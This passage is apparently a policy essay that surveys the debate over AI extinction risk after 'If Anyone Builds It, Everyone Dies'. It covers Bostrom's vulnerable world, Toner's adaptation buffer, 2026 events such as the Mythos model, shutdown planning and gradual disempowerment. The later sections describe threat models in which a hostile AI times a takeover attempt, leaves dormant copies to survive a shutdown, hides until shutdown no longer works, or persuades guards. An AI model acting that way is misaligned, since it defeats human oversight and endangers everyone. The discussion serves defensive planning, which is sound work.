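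Critics have questioned nearly every step of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clara Collier's review objects that if progress is continuous, people will get more than one attempt, because each system will be only a little stronger than the last. *Contra Collier on IABIED* is a rebuttal to that review. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, another reply, grants that an AI system might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected more powerful systems to replace it. Such an attempt would warn people, but they would not learn from it how a system would behave once it could be confident of winning.

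The number of attempts people get depends partly on when a hostile system would act. If it acts as soon as it has a 10% chance of succeeding, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and learning something, compared with 5% if it waits until its own chance is 95%. Continuous progress in AI makes an early attempt possible but doesn't guarantee one.

Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. On the second question, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated attack on the whole world without being noticed. This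 reasonably supports a lower *e*, and the delay would give people more time to respond. It is less reassuring about permanent disempowerment, because a system that controlled the economy and the armed forces would not need to kill everyone to stay in charge.

### What each side makes of 2026

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published in September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien review the year since the book came out. They point to the break-in at Hugging Face and to how slowly OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

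The break-in fits both positions. The damage was repairable, so developers got a second attempt. But if a much more capable system had escaped in the same way, a later correction might not have helped.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI will advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that leads to systems that can do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor consider out of reach. If that is right, past technologies are a poor guide to how much time society will have to adapt.

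Some of the dispute disappears once we separate misuse from loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction is mostly about misuse. Screening DNA orders and patching software help against misuse no matter which model the attacker used, but they would do much less against a superintelligence that could look for a way around all such measures. One can consistently agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about hackers and with MIRI about superintelligence.

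### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Misuse could also cause damage that cannot be repaired. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are hard to get, but if anyone could have made one at home from common materials, cities might not have survived. Bostrom hypothesised that if people keep inventing, they will eventually draw a black ball, and that ordinary policing and international cooperation would be too weak to cope with it.

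Ordinary defences might not be enough. If one person in 10 million wanted to use such a technology, the world would have about 800 of them. Stopping 99.9% of attempts would be excellent protection against fraud, but with 800 independent attempts there would still be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded, and even one success might be more than society could tolerate.

Bostrom considered much stronger global governance and surveillance as possible remedies, including a device that everyone would wear so that the authorities could check what they were doing. He did not claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis was true, and he recognised that such surveillance could entrench a tyranny. That danger is a large part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restriction. A permanent tyranny would also be a form of disempowerment, so a remedy for one irrecoverable failure could cause another.

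Restriction is also harder to maintain when many organisations hold a dangerous model, even if each is unlikely to leak it. If 20 organisations each have an independent 5% chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 64%. Restriction is more likely to work if very few organisations can build the technology, or if it needs something that inspectors can find.

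In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He argues that developing superintelligence fairly soon could be worth a substantial risk, because it might save many of them from disease and ageing, but that a short pause near the end of development may be wise.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a middle position in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but thinks that trying to keep models capable of this scarce indefinitely would be ineffective and would threaten freedom. One reason, which Bernardi and colleagues also stress, is that matching a new AI ability gets cheaper over time. Within a couple of years, a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster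 may run on a powerful home computer.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, they could build the newest models into defensive software and help infrastructure companies rework their security. For biological attacks, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens.

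Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the wide release of new abilities and by improving testing so that it can show when an ability is coming. If hospitals need 18 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and public models catch up with the best ones in six months, the hospitals are exposed for 12 months. If developers delay release by three months and forecasters give six months' warning, the exposure falls to three months.

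Toner's argument applies to fixed abilities, such as helping a novice make a known virus. Limiting who can build the most advanced system at any given time is more practical, because that currently takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to track than a few chips in a basement. Toner therefore sees some promise in using export controls on chips for that purpose. MIRI also cares most about this kind of restriction, which avoids some of the objections to policing every laptop.

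Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough, and says it is not meant to address AI takeover. People have a lot of experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but none with machines more capable than themselves.

### Are the buffers long enough?

The clearest test so far began in spring 2026. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, Anthropic had found by March that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Anthropic did not release the model widely, and in April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave key companies a head start in finding and fixing their own weaknesses. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model at that time would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, possibly about $1 trillion. Even if the estimate is several times too high, a delay of a few months was very valuable.

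The head start went to organisations that could use it. A large technology company can have hundreds of engineers work on its flaws at once, while a small water company may have none. If public models are only a few months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor estimate, the water company's time to prepare may have run out before it began.

Rushing to use the buffer can also cause failures, as hurried security patches may have done at the banks in November. This is another reason to have fallbacks in place beforehand.

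Buffers can also overlap. If a new danger appears once a year and each takes 18 months to prepare for, governments are preparing for one or two at any time. If one appears every three months, they are preparing for six at once and need the same specialists for all of them. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive at once, together with economic and political turmoil.

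AI developers, too, have begun to say they need more time. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

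As a small first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström imagines that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous systems. The six waits would total 12 weeks, which would help a bank finish patching its software but would hardly be enough to start a vaccine programme.

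Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) estimates about an even chance of superintelligence by early 2028 without a slowdown. If it arrives by then, a two-year project to protect hospitals that began in November 2026 would finish too late. Forecasts like this are very uncertain, and someone who expects slower progress can reasonably be more optimistic about adapting. But buffers were already short in 2026, before superintelligence, so relying on them without also trying to lengthen them would be unwise.

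### Surviving a shutdown

If an AI system escapes human control, people may still be able to stop it by switching off what it runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists what such a system would need to operate around the world: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. Governments could cut off any of these, but people also depend on most of them.

The paper recommends an automatic circuit breaker for AI systems that cause harm by accident, for example by competing for electricity faster than anyone can supervise. The breaker can stop the systems and then reset, much as stock exchanges pause trading. An AI system that is deliberately resisting control would adapt to a fixed response, so officials would instead escalate in steps, from closer monitoring to isolating networks and, in the extreme case, shutting down power and production. The paper acknowledges that a shutdown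 this extreme could itself be catastrophic.

Officials will hesitate to order something so harmful on uncertain evidence. A simple rule is to shut down when:

probability that the threat is real > cost of the shutdown ÷ loss it would prevent

If a shutdown would cost $1 trillion and prevent a loss of $20 trillion, officials should order it once the probability of that loss passes 5%. If preparation has reduced the cost to $100 billion, they can act at 0.5%, which might be days earlier. Nobody can reliably estimate the loss from an irrecoverable failure, but whatever its size, officials can order a cheaper shutdown sooner. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* therefore concludes that preparing for shutdowns indirectly reduces the risk of extinction.

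The shutdown also has to last long enough for officials to remove any dormant copies of itself that a hostile system might have left on many devices. If they restored the networks sooner, the system could start again. Suppose removing the copies takes three weeks. A country whose pharmacies run short of insulin after one week can't wait that long, however determined its leaders are.

The paper's priorities for preparation are food, medicine and power. A country would need stocks that last at least as long as the shutdown, and shops that could sell food without a working payment network. Hospitals and utilities would need fallbacks that don't use the same data centres. It would help a great deal if operators could switch off the computers that run AI and leave on those that run payments and telephones, but they may not be able to if both share a building or a cloud provider. The plans should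 be kept on paper because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out, a plan for a power cut shouldn't be stored on a computer.

Someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown. In *Import AI 473*, Jack Clark (2026) summarises a strategy from the research organisation RAND for keeping the United States' options open on the way to superintelligence, partly by preparing "break-glass plans" for crises. But one country's plan might not be enough, because a system with copies abroad could survive a shutdown at home.

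A clever enough AI system might wait to act until a shutdown could no longer stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes making this harder with safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, a power station could have a shutdown control that people must operate by hand, and robots could reject any command without a cryptographic key. The system would then have to rely on methods that are more likely to fail or expose it, such as persuading a guard. The paper also predicts that credible shutdown plans will deter such a system by making its success less certain. They might, but they might equally lead it to wait and hide for longer, which is a good reason not to treat a shutdown plan as a substitute for prevention.

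### Losing control without a disaster

People could also lose the ability to switch AI off even if no AI system resists them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies loss of control as accidental if society depends on AI for so long that people lose essential skills or can no longer agree to shut it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen across a whole society. Governments and companies have had to give some weight to what people want because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, they would have less reason to do so, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

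People can hand over work without losing control. Passengers let autopilots fly them, and voters leave interest rates to central banks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation becomes an existential problem only if people permanently lose influence. They have not reached that point if they can still overrule the AI, replace it, and change the institutions that use it. AI may also give people more influence, for example by helping citizens understand a budget that only specialists could follow before.

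When control is lost gradually, no single step looks like a failure. Suppose that each year a government loses the practical ability to reverse 10% of the decisions it could still reverse the year before, because the staff who understood them have left. After one year it can still reverse 90% of them, and few people would object. After seven years it can reverse fewer than half, and after twenty only 12%. Throughout this time, the AI might meet every limit on outages and errors, because the gradual loss would not be recorded as either.

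Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include a similar danger among the ways humanity could eventually die out. A society might settle into a structure that can no longer adapt, survive comfortably for hundreds or thousands of years, and then meet a threat that its ancestors could have handled. Lost abilities become harder to restore as the people who had them die, so waiting for proof of harm is riskier with this kind of loss than with an outage.

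A government could watch for this kind of loss by regularly testing how long essential services can run without AI, and by asking staff to reverse a sample of the AI's decisions. These tests would fit into the drills that a shutdown plan needs anyway. If services could run for 30 days in one test, 20 days a year later and 12 the year after that, the government would know that the country was losing its ability to switch AI off, and could begin to rebuild that ability before any service failed.
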